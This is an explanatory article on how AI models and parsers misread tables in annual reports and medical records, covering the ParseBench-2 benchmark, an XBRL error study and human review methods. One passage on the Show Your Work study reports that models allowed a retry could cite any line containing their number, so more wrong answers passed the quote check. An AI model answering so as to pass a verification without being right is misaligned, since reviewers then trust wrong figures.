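# How AI misreads tables in financial and medical records, and whether human review catches the errors

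## How a number in a table gets its meaning, and how a model can lose it

Table extraction means copying figures from tables in documents into a database or spreadsheet, where software can search, add and compare them. Financial analysts need it for annual reports and fund portfolios, and hospitals and medical researchers need it for laboratory reports, patient charts and published trials. For a long time, people copied the figures by hand or with programs that someone had to set up for each page layout. Many organisations now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can work on layouts they haven't been set up for.

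A model can copy every digit of a figure correctly and still assign it to the wrong year, the wrong line of the accounts or the wrong patient. This error, called a structural misreading, is hard to spot because the figure is a believable size and appears on the page, so a quick look at the source seems to confirm it. Researchers have mostly studied separately how often such errors happen, what they lead to, and whether human reviewers catch them. All three questions depend on how a number in a table gets its meaning.

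### The parts of a table

A cell is one box in a table's grid, and the number in it means nothing on its own. The number 1,260 could be a price, a dose in milligrams or a head count. In the income table below, for an invented company, it is a year's licence fees in thousands of dollars.

| Income statement (in thousands of dollars) | Year ended 31 December | |
|---|---|---|
| | 2025 | 2024 |
| Revenue | 8,420 | 7,950 |
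| Operating expenses | | |
|   Staff | 4,310 | 4,085 |
|   Licence fees | 1,260 | 1,340¹ |
| Operating profit | 2,850 | 2,525 |

¹ Includes a one-off settlement of 150.

The text that gives 1,260 its meaning is all outside the cell. The row label, Licence fees, names the item. The heading above it, Operating expenses, shows that the company paid this money; a software firm could instead list licence fees as income. The column heading gives the year, and the heading over both columns shows that the figures cover a full year, where a quarterly report would cover three months. The unit line makes 1,260 mean $1.26 million. Licence fees seem to fall from 1,340 in 2024 to 1,260, but according to the footnote, the 2024 figure includes a settlement. Without the settlement it would be 1,190, so the underlying cost rose.

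Headings stacked like this above or beside a cell form its header hierarchy. Medical tables have these hierarchies too. Each test in a laboratory report has a row, often under a group label such as "Lipid panel", with a column for the unit and perhaps one for each date. The most important label, the patient's name, is usually outside the grid at the top of the page.

W3C's *Tables Tutorial*, a guide for web authors from the organisation that sets web standards, sorts tables by how hard it is to state which headers belong to which cell. In a simple table, every data cell has one row header and one column header. In harder cases, a header spans several columns or rows, or several header cells apply to a single data cell. When the layout is too complex to match headers to cells strictly by row or column, the tutorial recommends giving each header an identifier and listing, on every data cell,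 the headers that apply to it. A printed page has no such list, so readers work out which headers apply from position, indentation, ruled lines and bold type, mostly without noticing.

### From the page to the database

Suppose an analyst wants the company's 2025 licence fees in a database. The figure, 1,260, passes through several pieces of software on the way, and each can drop some of the information around it.

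The page arrives as a PDF or a scan. A scan is a picture and holds no text. A PDF usually stores characters and their positions, which is enough to draw the table, but often nothing in the file marks a row or a column. The stored characters may also be wrong. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) uses budget files from the Indian state of Karnataka, which often store regional-language text as unrelated Latin characters and rely on a special font to draw the right shapes. The page looks correct to a person, but software that copies the stored characters gets nonsense. The paper's method avoids this by turning every page into a high-resolution image and discarding the stored text.

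Software then has to turn the shapes on the page into characters. Optical character recognition (OCR) software does this as a separate step, while a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, reads the page image directly. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that ranks errors by how badly they mislead, lists the errors to expect in tables, with likely causes. A speck on the paper becomes a decimal point. The parentheses that accountants put around a negative number disappear, which turns a loss into a profit. A raised footnote mark joins the number beside it, so that 1,340¹ would come out as 13,401. A vision-language model has access to the indentation and ruled lines, which plain OCR text does not preserve. But models also fill in cells that are blank on the page, an error that Doulcet and colleagues consider typical of sparse tables.

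Layout detection, which in many systems comes before text recognition, finds the table and locates its rows and columns. *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) divides systems into pipelines of separate components, general vision-language models, and vision-language models specialised for documents. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how, in a pipeline, later components take a badly drawn region as their input and can hardly recover from the mistake. On the income table, a program that stops at a ruled line above Operating profit loses the last row. One that treats the second line of a long label as a new row creates a row without values. One that misses a single row boundary can move every value up a line.

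A language model takes in text as one long sequence, so unless the model works from an image of the table, software must first write the grid out as text, a step called serialization. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) describe in *LTEM* how the model must then work out from the sequence which cells are headings, how far each heading extends and which headings stand above others. Some text formats preserve more of this structure than others. CSV, which separates values with commas, and Markdown, a light markup that puts vertical bars between cells, cannot express a merged cell, which spans several columns or rows. HTML and LaTeX, the markup languages of web pages and scientific papers, can, but they produce much longer text.

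Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026), in *FinSheet-Bench*, spell out one common conversion, from an Excel workbook to comma-separated text. A script reads the cells from left to right and top to bottom. From a merged cell it keeps the value in the top left corner and writes blanks for the rest. Bold type, underlining, background colour, borders and indentation all go, although in financial spreadsheets bold type typically marks a subtotal or a section heading and colour sets one fund apart from the next. Rows that someone has hidden in Excel come out as ordinary rows. The same conversion would turn the income table into this:

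```
Income statement (in thousands of dollars),Year ended 31 December,
,2025,2024
Revenue,8420,7950
Operating expenses,,
Staff,4310,4085
Licence fees,1260,1340
Operating profit,2850,2525
1 Includes a one-off settlement of 150,,
```

Every digit is still there, but "Year ended 31 December" now appears above 2025 only, nothing shows where the operating expenses end, and the footnote is no longer linked to 1,340, because a numeric cell cannot hold a footnote mark. A person who knows accounts can work out the missing information, and a model often can too, but with a less familiar table this becomes guesswork.

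A blank cell keeps the values after it in the correct columns. If the company had paid no licence fees in 2025 and left that cell empty, a converter that skips empty cells would move the 1,340 one column to the left, into 2025.

Text pasted from a PDF may have no separators. *TEN* (Mehrotra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a clinical table in this form, with average blood values for groups of patients before a transplant, one month after it and six months after it. The label for fasting glucose evidently stood halfway down its three rows on the page, so in the pasted text it appears on the second line, after the "Before" values that belong to it. The label for triglycerides, a blood fat, has the same position. As a result, the pre-transplant triglyceride value, 100.78, comes directly after the glucose lines and before its own label. Anyone who reads straight down will take it for a glucose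 value, and it would be a plausible one.

When a table runs onto a second page, its headings may appear only on the first. If a page break fell after the line "Operating expenses", the next page would open with "Staff" and "Licence fees" but show no years, unit or parent heading. Systems that work page by page therefore need a way to join the pieces. *LingDT-VL-OCR* (2026) presents a rule for long financial documents. Once two fragments pass some earlier tests, the software treats the later one as a continuation if it has no heading or repeats the earlier fragment's heading. *PubTables-v2* (2025) shows a model two neighbouring pages and has it predict whether the last table on the first page continues onto the second. Aggarwal and colleagues give the model each new page along with the data it extracted from the previous one. This preserves the context but presumably also carries forward any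 mistakes in that data.

At the end of the chain, the model answers and a program stores the answer. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction using the SciEx Framework* (Li, Sadekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a full system of this kind for research papers. The system cuts each document into pieces, and a search picks out the few that best match the request. The model then fills in a schema, a fixed list of fields with a data type for each. The system records the source document and piece beside every value, and writes "null" where the search finds no evidence.

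Meaning can still be lost at this late stage. The search may return the piece of the document with the row but not the one with the unit line. Or the schema may have no place for information the model read correctly. A field that accepts only a number will hold 1260, but the fact that the figure is in thousands of dollars and any footnote will be lost unless someone made fields for them. Without a record of where the figure came from, whoever checks the entry later has to search the whole document for it.

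### Five ways to misread the same table

The losses along the way produce different kinds of error. Here are five of them on the income table.

| What goes wrong | What the database then holds | Every digit intact? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit misread | Revenue 2025: 3,420 | No | Character error |
| All values slip by one row | 2025: revenue 4,310, staff 1,260, licence fees 2,850, operating profit 8,420 | Yes | Structural misreading |
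| The two year columns change places | Revenue 2025: 7,950; revenue 2024: 8,420 | Yes | Structural misreading |
| The unit line disappears | Revenue 2025: $8,420 | Yes | Scale error |
| The parent heading disappears | Licence fees 2025: 1,260, with nothing to mark them as a cost | Yes | Structural misreading |

A character error is a wrong digit, sign or decimal point. It is the only one of the five errors that changes a digit. A reviewer can catch this one by searching the page for 3,420, which does not appear there.

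The one-row slip is obvious to anyone who sees the whole column, because the company's profit is now almost twice its revenue. But an analyst who asked only for staff costs gets 1,260 and has no reason to doubt it. Swapping the years is harder to catch even with the full table, because the rows are still consistent with each other. The swap turns revenue growth of 5.9% into a fall of 5.6%, and a rise of about 13% in operating profit into a drop of 11%.

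In a scale error, the digits are right but the magnitude is wrong, here by a factor of a thousand. Most people would question revenue of $8,420, but they might miss the same error in a single small item, especially in a database that combines companies reporting in thousands with others reporting in millions. Indian state budgets have a similar problem because, as Aggarwal and colleagues note, they use thousands, lakhs (100,000) and crores (10 million).

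A missing parent heading causes harm when a model or a person supplies the wrong one. For example, if someone mistakes the licence fees for income and adds them to revenue, the company's 2025 income comes out as 9,680 instead of 8,420, even though both numbers in the sum match the page.

Two further kinds of error are omissions and invented values. An omission is a value that is in the source but missing from the extraction, such as the operating profit when the software stops one line early. A checker can't find it by going through the extracted values one at a time, and has to start from the page and look for what the extraction left out. An invented value is one that appears in the extraction but not in the source. One example from Doulcet and colleagues is an extra row labeled "Other" with believable numbers, which would look normal on an income statement.

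### How people check the output

In human verification, a person compares the AI's extraction with the source and corrects it. A checker who only confirms that 1,260 appears on the page can rule out a character error or an invented value, but would miss all four of the errors that leave the digits intact. To catch those, the checker must trace the row to its label and parent heading and the column to its year, then find the unit line, which takes much of the time the extraction was meant to save.

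In independent double extraction, two parties, either two people or a person and a model, extract the same data without seeing each other's work. Someone then compares the results and resolves any differences by checking the source. This exposes errors that only one of them makes. If both overlook a unit line three pages earlier, their wrong figures will match and the comparison will miss the error.

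Under exception review, a person looks only at items that a system has flagged, which may be because a sum does not add up, a second model disagrees, or a confidence score is low. The Karnataka project works this way. The budget has totals at many levels, so software can test whether the extracted parts add up to them. When a test fails, the program prints the page and line for someone to inspect. Exception review saves the most labour of the three arrangements, but every wrong figure that triggers no flag enters the database without anyone looking at it.

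Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person may approve a wrong figure because the system produced it, or may stop looking for problems because the system reported none. Human verification makes the first mistake more likely because the checker sees the machine's answer before forming their own. Exception review makes the second more likely. Independent double extraction hides the machine's answer until the two answers are compared, but the bias can return when someone has to decide which one is right.

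## ParseBench-2: scoring table errors by how badly they mislead

Developers test table-reading software on benchmarks, which are sets of pages paired with correct extractions. A scoring program compares the software's output with the correct version and gives a score, usually out of 100. Most of these programs measure how much of the output matches, so an extraction can score high even if it puts this year's profit under last year's heading.

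ParseBench-2, which Doulcet and colleagues published in November 2026, takes off more points for errors that can mislead a reader than for errors that only look untidy. It has 4,317 pages from 2,645 documents, and 1,753 of the pages test tables. Half of the tables score comes from a core collection of 500 pages, and the other half comes equally from four harder collections: complex headings, insurance rate filings, financial tables and dense tables. None of these collections is specifically medical, so the results apply more directly to annual reports than to patient charts.

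### Why similarity scores miss structural errors

Two common similarity measures for tables are TEDS, which compares the HTML structure of two tables, and GriTS, which lines up their grids cell by cell. Both average the differences over the whole table, so a few wrong numbers in a big table barely lower the score. The first version of ParseBench used GTRM, which combines GriTS with a row-by-row comparison. A table of 459 cells with ten wrong numbers still scored 98.7 on GTRM. A table with its rows and columns swapped scored only 13.2, lower than a table with half its rows missing.

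Structural misreadings can lower the score even less. Swapping the two year headings in the invented company's income statement changes only two cells but puts all eight figures under the wrong year.

Invented content can go unnoticed too. On one text page, the parser Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that is not in the document. The text measure in the first version of ParseBench scored this output 98.6, the same as a correct one. ParseBench-2 scores the output with the invented table 58.7 and the correct one 100. In the first version's paper, *ParseBench*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) had themselves criticised text-similarity metrics for missing failures that matter to AI agents.

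For tables, the new version compares facts instead of cells. It turns each figure into a triple made up of all its row labels, all its column headings and its value. The company's staff costs would become "Operating expenses / Staff", "Year ended 31 December / 2025" and "4,310". If the years are swapped, all eight triples are wrong. A triple with the correct labels gets full credit if the value is the same, 90% if the number is the same but in another notation, half if the unit is lost, and nothing if any digit differs.

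### Four levels of severity

Before they wrote the scoring program, Doulcet and colleagues decided how many points to deduct for each kind of error. They call this list of deductions a severity policy.

| Level | Meaning | Required loss, out of 100 | Example in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Can mislead a reader | At least 10 | Two column headings change places |
| Major | Leaves a visible gap | At least 5 | Some filled cells come out empty |
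| Minor | Preserves the meaning | 1 to 25 | A blank row appears under the headings |
| Benign | Gives the same information in another form | 0 | Blank cells contain dashes |

The researchers then took correct extractions, made one change to each, and checked whether the score fell by the required amount. When it didn't, an AI coding agent proposed a change to the scoring program, which the researchers reviewed. In one test, they inserted a decimal point, so that 35 became 3.5. At first the program treated some of these changes as rewording, and only 56% of the 45 test tables lost the required ten points. Revising the program raised that share to 98%.

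The policy lists 27 critical errors for tables. Sorted by kind of error, they are:

| Kind of error | Critical types | What the list includes |
|---|---|---|
| Structural misreading | 12 | All values slip one row; headings slide one column; two row labels change places; a heading shows the wrong year; a skipped blank shifts the values after it; the headings are missing |
| Character error | 8 | A digit is wrong; a minus sign appears or disappears; a decimal point moves; a footnote mark joins a number |
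| Omission | 4 | Rows, a column, the final total or the whole table are missing |
| Invented value | 3 | A plausible extra row or table appears; blank cells acquire content |

Some of the ratings are debatable. Losing the title row along with its unit, such as "USD thousands", counts as major because a reader can see that something is missing, but nobody would see the gap in a database field that holds only a number. Losing group labels is also rated only major, although on the income statement it could make a cost look like income. Doulcet and colleagues say the policy is their own expert judgment, and users can change the penalties and recompute the scores. The paper is also inconsistent about tables with exchanged rows and columns, which are critical in its list but count as one major error under its scoring rules if every value keeps its labels.

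### One page through the formula

Each page gets a parsing score, which measures how much of the content the software recovered, and a severity cap, which starts at 100 and falls with each error the scoring program detects. The final score is the lower of the two.

Suppose an annual report has a page with one table of 160 figures, in 20 rows and 8 columns. The software gets everything right except three figures in three different columns, where it has copied the number from the row below. The parsing score is the share of correct triples, 157 out of 160, or 98.1. (If the output has missing or extra figures, the formula takes both into account, and it also subtracts points for rows in the wrong order.)

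The first critical error lowers the cap by 10 points. On tables with more than 80 cells, each further one counts for less, in proportion to 80 divided by the number of cells. Here that is one half:

```
critical errors counted = 1 + (3 - 1) × 80/160 = 2
severity cap            = 100 - 10 × 2         = 80
final score             = lower of 98.1 and 80 = 80
```

If only one figure were wrong, the parsing score would be 99.4 and the final score 90. Major errors lower the cap by 5 points each and minor errors by 1, with the same reduction for large tables. Minor errors together can lower the cap by no more than 15 points.

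ParseBench-2 counts three or more errors of the same severity in one column as a single error. If a whole column shifts by one row, all 20 of its figures are wrong, but the cap only falls to 90. The parsing score, 87.5, is lower, so it becomes the final score. The page with 20 wrong figures therefore scores higher than the page with three. One argument for this rule is that the 20 errors have one cause and may be easier to spot. But someone who looks up a single figure is almost seven times as likely to get a wrong one on that page as on the page with three errors.

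### Where current systems stand

Doulcet and colleagues tested 19 configurations of document parsers, which are products built for this job, along with 16 of general vision-language models and 9 of open-weight models that anyone can download. These are the six highest scores on tables:

| System | All tables | Complex headings | Financial tables | Core table pages where the cap set the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
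| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 94.6 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.1 | 84.5 | 96.3 | 17% |
| Gemini 4 argon (low) | 92.8 | 87.4 | 94.2 | 23% |
| GPT-6.1 terra (low) | 92.2 | 72.0 | 95.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9 | 82.4 | 94.0 | 26% |
| Datalab (Accurate) | 90.3 | 82.9 | 93.2 | 32% |

LlamaParse and Datalab are document parsers, and the other four are general models. The median general model did better on tables than the median parser. The best open-weight model, Infinity-Parser2 Pro, scored 86.2. Good results no longer cost much. Muse Ember, a small model from Meta, scored 89.0 for about 0.2 cents per page, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost 6.5 cents.

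The top two systems are half a point apart, which is too little to call a winner, especially as each system ran only once. LlamaParse leads mainly because of its score on complex headings, while Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead by 2.6 points on financial tables. Most systems are still weakest on stacked headings. GPT-6.1 terra scores 95.4 on financial tables but 72.0 on complex headings, and the cheaper, non-agentic version of the parser Reducto scores 38.1 on complex headings. Anyone choosing software for tables with several layers of headings would learn more from the complex-headings score than from the overall score.

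### What a score of 94 means for a single page

A score of 94.6 is an average of page scores. It doesn't mean that 94.6% of the figures are right or that 94.6% of the pages are free of serious errors. Very different sets of 100 pages can produce the same score. In one set, 54 pages could have one critical error each while the other 46 are perfect. In another, the software could fail completely on five or six pages and read the rest without a mistake. In a third, every page could have small gaps but no critical errors.

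The formula sets an upper limit on the share of pages where the program detected a critical error, because each such page scores at most 90 and so loses at least ten points. On financial tables, Claude Opus 5.5 loses 3.7 points on average, so at most 37% of those pages can contain a detected critical error. For LlamaParse, which loses 6.3 points, the limit is 63%. The lower limit is zero in both cases, because major and minor errors could account for all the lost points.

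The last column of the table shows how often detected errors pulled a page's score below its parsing score, which happened to Claude Opus 5.5 on 17% of the core table pages. A measure of recovered content alone would have overrated these pages. But the 17% isn't the share of pages with critical errors, because major or minor errors can also have this effect, and a page with critical errors isn't counted if its parsing score was already lower than the cap.

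Doulcet and colleagues also counted errors directly, but they pooled the core pages for text, formatting, tables, charts and forms. LlamaParse made 0.63 critical errors per page and Claude Opus 5.5 made 0.75. Charts can dominate such a count. Mistral OCR 4.1 scores 81.8 on tables in both configurations, but the one that barely extracts chart data makes 2.02 critical errors per page, while the one that attempts to extract more of it makes 7.13. The pooled figures can't be used to tell how often a leading system puts a value in the wrong row or under the wrong heading. A company would have to run the software on its own documents and count the errors by type to find out.

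Even a low error rate per page adds up. If one table page in ten had a critical error, and errors occurred independently across pages, a report with 20 table pages would have an 88% chance of containing at least one.

### Testing the older metrics

To compare ParseBench-2's scoring with older methods, Doulcet and colleagues made known changes to the correct extractions of 100 table pages. They then checked whether each metric deducted the points the severity policy requires, and gave it a policy agreement score. Each metric starts at 100 and loses up to 50 points for failing critical tests, up to 30 for major tests and up to 20 for minor tests. It can lose up to 100 more for deducting points for benign changes, so the score can be negative.

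On tables, the ParseBench-2 metric scored 87.8 and GTRM scored −9.7. Most of this gap arose because GTRM penalized harmless differences in format. It took points off for 80% of these benign changes, which lowered its score by 80 points. Its failures on real errors lowered the score by only about 30 more, compared with 12 for ParseBench-2, although GTRM still missed too many serious errors.

The best of the other metrics was T-LAG, which compares how neighbouring cells relate and scored 58.2. It comes from PulseBench-Tab, a table benchmark by the parser company Pulse. ParseBench-2's own parsing score reached only 50.0 without the cap, so almost all of ParseBench-2's advantage comes from the cap. The results also depend on the choice of pages, and in a smaller test on five sample pages, T-LAG scored 3.

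This evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the researchers tuned their metric on test changes like these. A high agreement score mostly confirms that the tuning worked. They don't test whether the policy matches the harm that errors do in practice, and leave that to future work.

Doulcet and colleagues also tested an AI model as a judge. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a page and two extractions of it, and asked it to pick the better one or call a tie. It usually preferred a correct extraction to one with an error. When both had errors, it picked the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons. When two extractions differed only in a harmless way, it often preferred one instead of calling a tie. The test covered text, formatting, charts and forms as well as tables. It used one model, one prompt and one judgment per comparison, so a stronger model or a more detailed prompt might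 do better. They also cite research in which AI judges agreed with human ratings of extracted tables more closely than TEDS and GriTS did. An AI judge may therefore be useful for rating overall quality but poor at deciding which of two errors is more dangerous.

### LlamaIndex's stake in the ranking

All the researchers behind ParseBench-2 work at LlamaIndex, the company that sells LlamaParse. LlamaParse came first overall with 90.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 85.7. It also came first in the original ParseBench. LlamaIndex's announcement of that benchmark, *Introducing ParseBench*, offers readers free LlamaParse credits.

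LlamaIndex chose the pages, the severity levels and the weight of each collection, so it could have improved LlamaParse with the errors it considers critical in mind. The general models all received the same prompt, and several ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better with more careful setup. But a competitor's model ranked first on the financial tables, which makes it less likely that LlamaIndex simply arranged the ranking to favour LlamaParse.

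Other vendors also test their own products. Extend's *Benchmarks* reports 95.7% accuracy for the company's Parse 2.0 on questions about documents from four regulated industries. In ParseBench-2, the same product comes fifth among the parsers and scores 84.2 on tables. The two numbers measure different things, since software can answer most questions about a document correctly and still make errors elsewhere on the page. But a buyer who sees only one number will get a very different impression of the product from a buyer who sees only the other.

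Benchmarks from outside these companies can't confirm the ranking. PubTabNet and FinTabNet, which Doulcet and colleagues describe as early single-task benchmarks, test whether software recognises the structure of academic and financial tables. The broader OmniDocBench consists mostly of academic and general documents. It scores tables mainly by their similarity to the correct table, so ten wrong numbers in a large table would barely change the score.

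## Five thousand US annual reports read in three formats

People who use a language model on an annual report often want a single figure, such as last year's revenue, rather than the whole table. *Can AI be trusted with financial data?* (first titled *AI determinants of success and failure*), by Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos, measures how often a model gets such figures wrong. It uses a random sample of 5,000 annual reports that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2014 and 2023. The researchers asked a model for 26 accounting figures, from total assets to current income tax expense. They supplied the data as plain text, HTML and XBRL, a filing format in which each reported number carries a machine-readable label, period and unit.

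Markelevich (2025), in a summary for XBRL US, which promotes the format, describes the model only as "an untrained LLM", presumably meaning a general model with no extra training on accounts. The team later repeated the test with a newer version of Google's Gemini, which suggests that the original was an earlier Gemini. The summary dates from July 2025, so the model is well behind the leaders in ParseBench-2. Its error rates are better evidence about the three formats than about what today's best models can do.

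| Share of answers that were wrong | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All figures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Figures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Figures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scale errors only | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

The first row comes from Lugo's news report for Thomson Reuters, *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, and the other rows come from Markelevich. At these rates, asking for all 26 figures from one report would produce an average of 4.7 wrong answers from plain text, 4.1 from HTML and 2.4 from XBRL.

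The notes are the pages after the main statements where a company breaks down and explains its figures. HTML hardly helped the model there, while XBRL cut the error rate by about three quarters. One reason may be that an XBRL label stays the same wherever the number appears, so a figure deep in a tax note is as easy to look up as total assets. But the error rates for notes are based on few questions. The two middle rows of the table average out to the first only if notes account for about a tenth of the answers, or two or three of the 26 figures.

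### Why XBRL nearly removes scale errors

Take an invented company with revenue of $4.2 billion. Its income statement shows 4,200, and the words "in millions" stand at the top of the table. A model that reads the text or HTML version has to connect the two. In XBRL, the company has already done so. It reports the same figure as a small record:

| Part of the record | Entry | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
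| Concept | Revenues | The item, from a standard list of accounting terms called a taxonomy |
| Value | 4200000000 | The amount in full dollars |
| Unit | USD | The currency |
| Context | c-1 | A reference to the company, the period and, where relevant, the business segment |

Markelevich told Lugo that XBRL's rules require amounts to be given "in raw dollars". The model therefore doesn't need to find a separate line stating the units.

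Markelevich puts scale errors at about half of all errors. They made up 45% of the errors in plain text and 37% in HTML, going by the rates in the table. Without them, the error rates would be about 10.1% for plain text, 9.9% for HTML and 9.1% for XBRL, assuming all the rates are based on the same answers. So nearly 90% of XBRL's advantage over the other two formats comes from having fewer scale errors.

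The same subtraction shows that almost all of HTML's advantage over plain text also comes from fewer scale errors. This is odd because HTML, unlike plain text, marks where each row and column begins, which ought to help a model match a number to its headings. Either the model could already reconstruct most tables from plain text, or its other mistakes had little to do with row and column structure.

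### The nine per cent that remain

Invented values explain only a small part of the errors left under XBRL. Lugo reports that they stayed under 2% when the model had the filing to work from. If that rate is also a share of all answers, at least seven of the nine percentage points of error must have other causes. Lugo says the typical mistakes across the study were taking the wrong figure from the filing or confusing one line item with another. These structural misreadings can still happen with XBRL because the model has to choose the right record.

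A model can choose the wrong concept. *When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) describes an experiment by Fastabend, head of the XBRL unit at BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. Fastabend loaded three years of SEC data on 100 leading companies into a database and asked a model five times which companies had higher revenue but lower net income in 2024. The five answers all differed, although every value in them was in the database. The SEC taxonomy has 80 concepts related to revenue, and the model had picked among them more or less at random. Fastabend then added a layer of code that selects the concept before the search, and repeated questions began to get the same answer. Fastabend, who has no background in finance, declined to promise that this answer was right, and a program that always picked the same wrong concept would be just as consistent.

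This may also be why the model did slightly worse on the main statements than on the notes once it had XBRL. A broad item such as revenue has many near-synonyms in the taxonomy, probably more than a narrow one such as current income tax expense.

A model can also find the right concept in the wrong context, which is like reading from the wrong column on a printed page. FinLLM Leaderboard's *XBRL Analytics* documents a failed attempt to calculate Coca-Cola's return on assets for 2023, which is net income divided by average total assets. The calculation required one income figure and two asset figures ($97,703 million for 2023 and $92,763 million for 2022), each with its own context. The model had the right formula, but it used context c-31 instead of c-1 and also got the assets wrong.

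Some of the remaining errors may come from the filings or the answer key rather than the model. Companies make mistakes when they label their numbers, and *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (2024) describes the error rate in XBRL filing as high but gives no figure. Markelevich mentions that the team used commercial databases, which often adjust companies' figures to fit common definitions. If the researchers took the correct answers from those databases, a model could copy revenue exactly as the company reported it and still be marked wrong.

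XBRL also works as a remedy only if someone has added the labels. US public companies, banks and utilities file in it, but a private equity fund's spreadsheet has no standard labels. Models don't seem able to add them reliably. XBRL International's *Beyond the Hype* reports a test called FinTagging, in which the best models matched extracted figures to the correct concept in the full US taxonomy only 17% of the time. The models were from 2025, and XBRL International has an interest in the result because it maintains the standard.

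*FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) found a large benefit from structured data in a different setting. Kim and Huang gave AI agents 500 questions that each asked for a specific financial figure. Claude Opus answered 19.8% correctly when it could only search the web and 90.8% when it could query a structured database built for the purpose, which still left about one answer in eleven wrong. The gap between the two scores was three to four times as large as for OpenAI's and Google's models. It includes cases where the agent never found the right document, so it can't be used to measure misreading. Both researchers work at Daloopa, which sells financial data.

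### Recent filings and newer models

When the team repeated its test with the newer Gemini, the model made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. Markelevich reported this in March 2026, so the test predates Gemini 4, which did well on ParseBench-2's financial tables.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten models on 90 more recent annual and quarterly filings from 45 large US companies, all but one from 2026. The models are small, open ones that run on a single consumer graphics card, which matters to organisations that don't want to send documents to an outside provider. The study doesn't cover frontier models. For each of 1,000 questions, a model received the text of three pages and had to give the number, its scale, the page and a word-for-word quote containing the number. The correct answers came from the companies' XBRL labels. An AI assistant, directed by Nandula,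 checked samples of the questions and accepted 98 of 100 in the last round.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B did best, with 82.7% of the answerable questions correct and properly supported. The weakest model managed 17.1%. Results depended heavily on where the figure stood:

| Type of figure | Average accuracy of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Main statements, current period | 79.2% |
| Units and per-share amounts | 50.5% |
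| Business segments | 46.0% |
| Numbers in running text | 41.4% |

Before the answers were graded, a program checked whether the cited page was one of the three, whether the quote appeared on it, and whether the number appeared in the quote. Many wrong answers failed this check, but 944 passed, as did 5,293 correct ones. Among answerable questions, about 15% of the answers that passed were therefore wrong, compared with about 5% for Qwen3.5-9B.

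Of the 944 wrong answers, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the correct line, and 13% were for the wrong item. The models had usually found the right line but misread what its numbers meant. Missing unit statements explained few of the scale and unit errors, whose share only fell from 57% to 54% when Nandula excluded 30 questions whose answer page had no such statement.

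One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to September 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, which contains four numbers, but answered −$2,874 million, while the answer key gives $3,145 million. Checking the quote against the page wouldn't reveal the error, because the quote matches and the line doesn't include the column headings.

For another 125 questions, the requested figure was on none of the three pages, so the correct answer was "not found". Of the ten models' 1,250 answers to these questions, 73 gave a number and passed the check. Nandula calls these numbers invented, but each had to appear in a genuine quote to pass. They were real figures for something else, so they are structural misreadings too.

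One fix was to tell the model which test its answer had failed and let it try once more. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check, and for four models it clearly increased them. A model that has to find a quote for its number can look for any line that contains the number. A second fix, letting models reason at length before answering, worked better. It reduced wrong answers that passed for all five ranked models that have a reasoning mode. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they fell from 112 to 56. However, the models generated 8 to 67 times as much text, and Qwen3.5-9B often hit its length limit before it reached an answer. Nandula also proposes a stricter check, in which the model must quote the column heading and the unit statement along with the line.

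### What a scale error does to a ratio

Analysts rarely use revenue on its own. They use it in ratios, where a scale error can become obvious or disappear.

Suppose the invented company, with revenue of $4,200 million, has a market value of $8.4 billion. Its price-to-sales ratio, which is market value divided by annual revenue, is 2. Its net profit is $420 million, its revenue the previous year was $4,000 million, and it has 12,000 employees. Now suppose a model misreads millions as thousands, either throughout the income statement or only in the latest revenue figure.

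| Measure | Correct | Whole table misread | Only the latest revenue misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-to-sales ratio | 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Price-to-earnings ratio | 20 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Revenue per employee | $350,000 | $350 | $350 |
| Profit margin | 10% | 10% | 10,000% |
| Revenue growth | 5% | 5% | −99.9% |

If an error multiplies the top of a fraction by *a* and the bottom by *b*, the result changes by a factor of *a*/*b*. When the model reads every figure in a table as one thousandth of its true value, *a* and *b* are equal for the profit margin, so the errors cancel out. The price-to-sales ratio divides a correct market value from the stock exchange by the misread sales figure, so it comes out a thousand times too high.

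If every figure in a set of accounts is too small by a factor of a thousand, the profit margin will still look sensible and the statements will still agree with each other. To catch the error, a checker has to compare the accounts with a number from outside the filing, such as the share price, the head count or last year's entry in the database.

Errors in two figures are more likely to cancel in a ratio if the same mistake affects both. A model that reads the table once and misses the unit line may get every figure wrong in the same way, while one that answers 26 separate questions may get the scale right for profit and wrong for revenue. If errors were independent, at the study's overall error rates a ratio of two figures would have at least one wrong input 33% of the time for plain text and 17.5% of the time for XBRL.

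### Which scale errors a reader would notice

Nobody who saw a price-to-sales ratio of 2,000 for an established company would believe it, but in a stock screen, often nobody sees it. An investor who asks for all companies with a ratio below 3 gets a list without this company, and nothing on the list shows that it is missing.

The revenue figure itself stands out less. Revenue of $4.2 million is absurd for a household name, but many small firms have revenue of that size, so a reader who doesn't know the company has no reason to question it.

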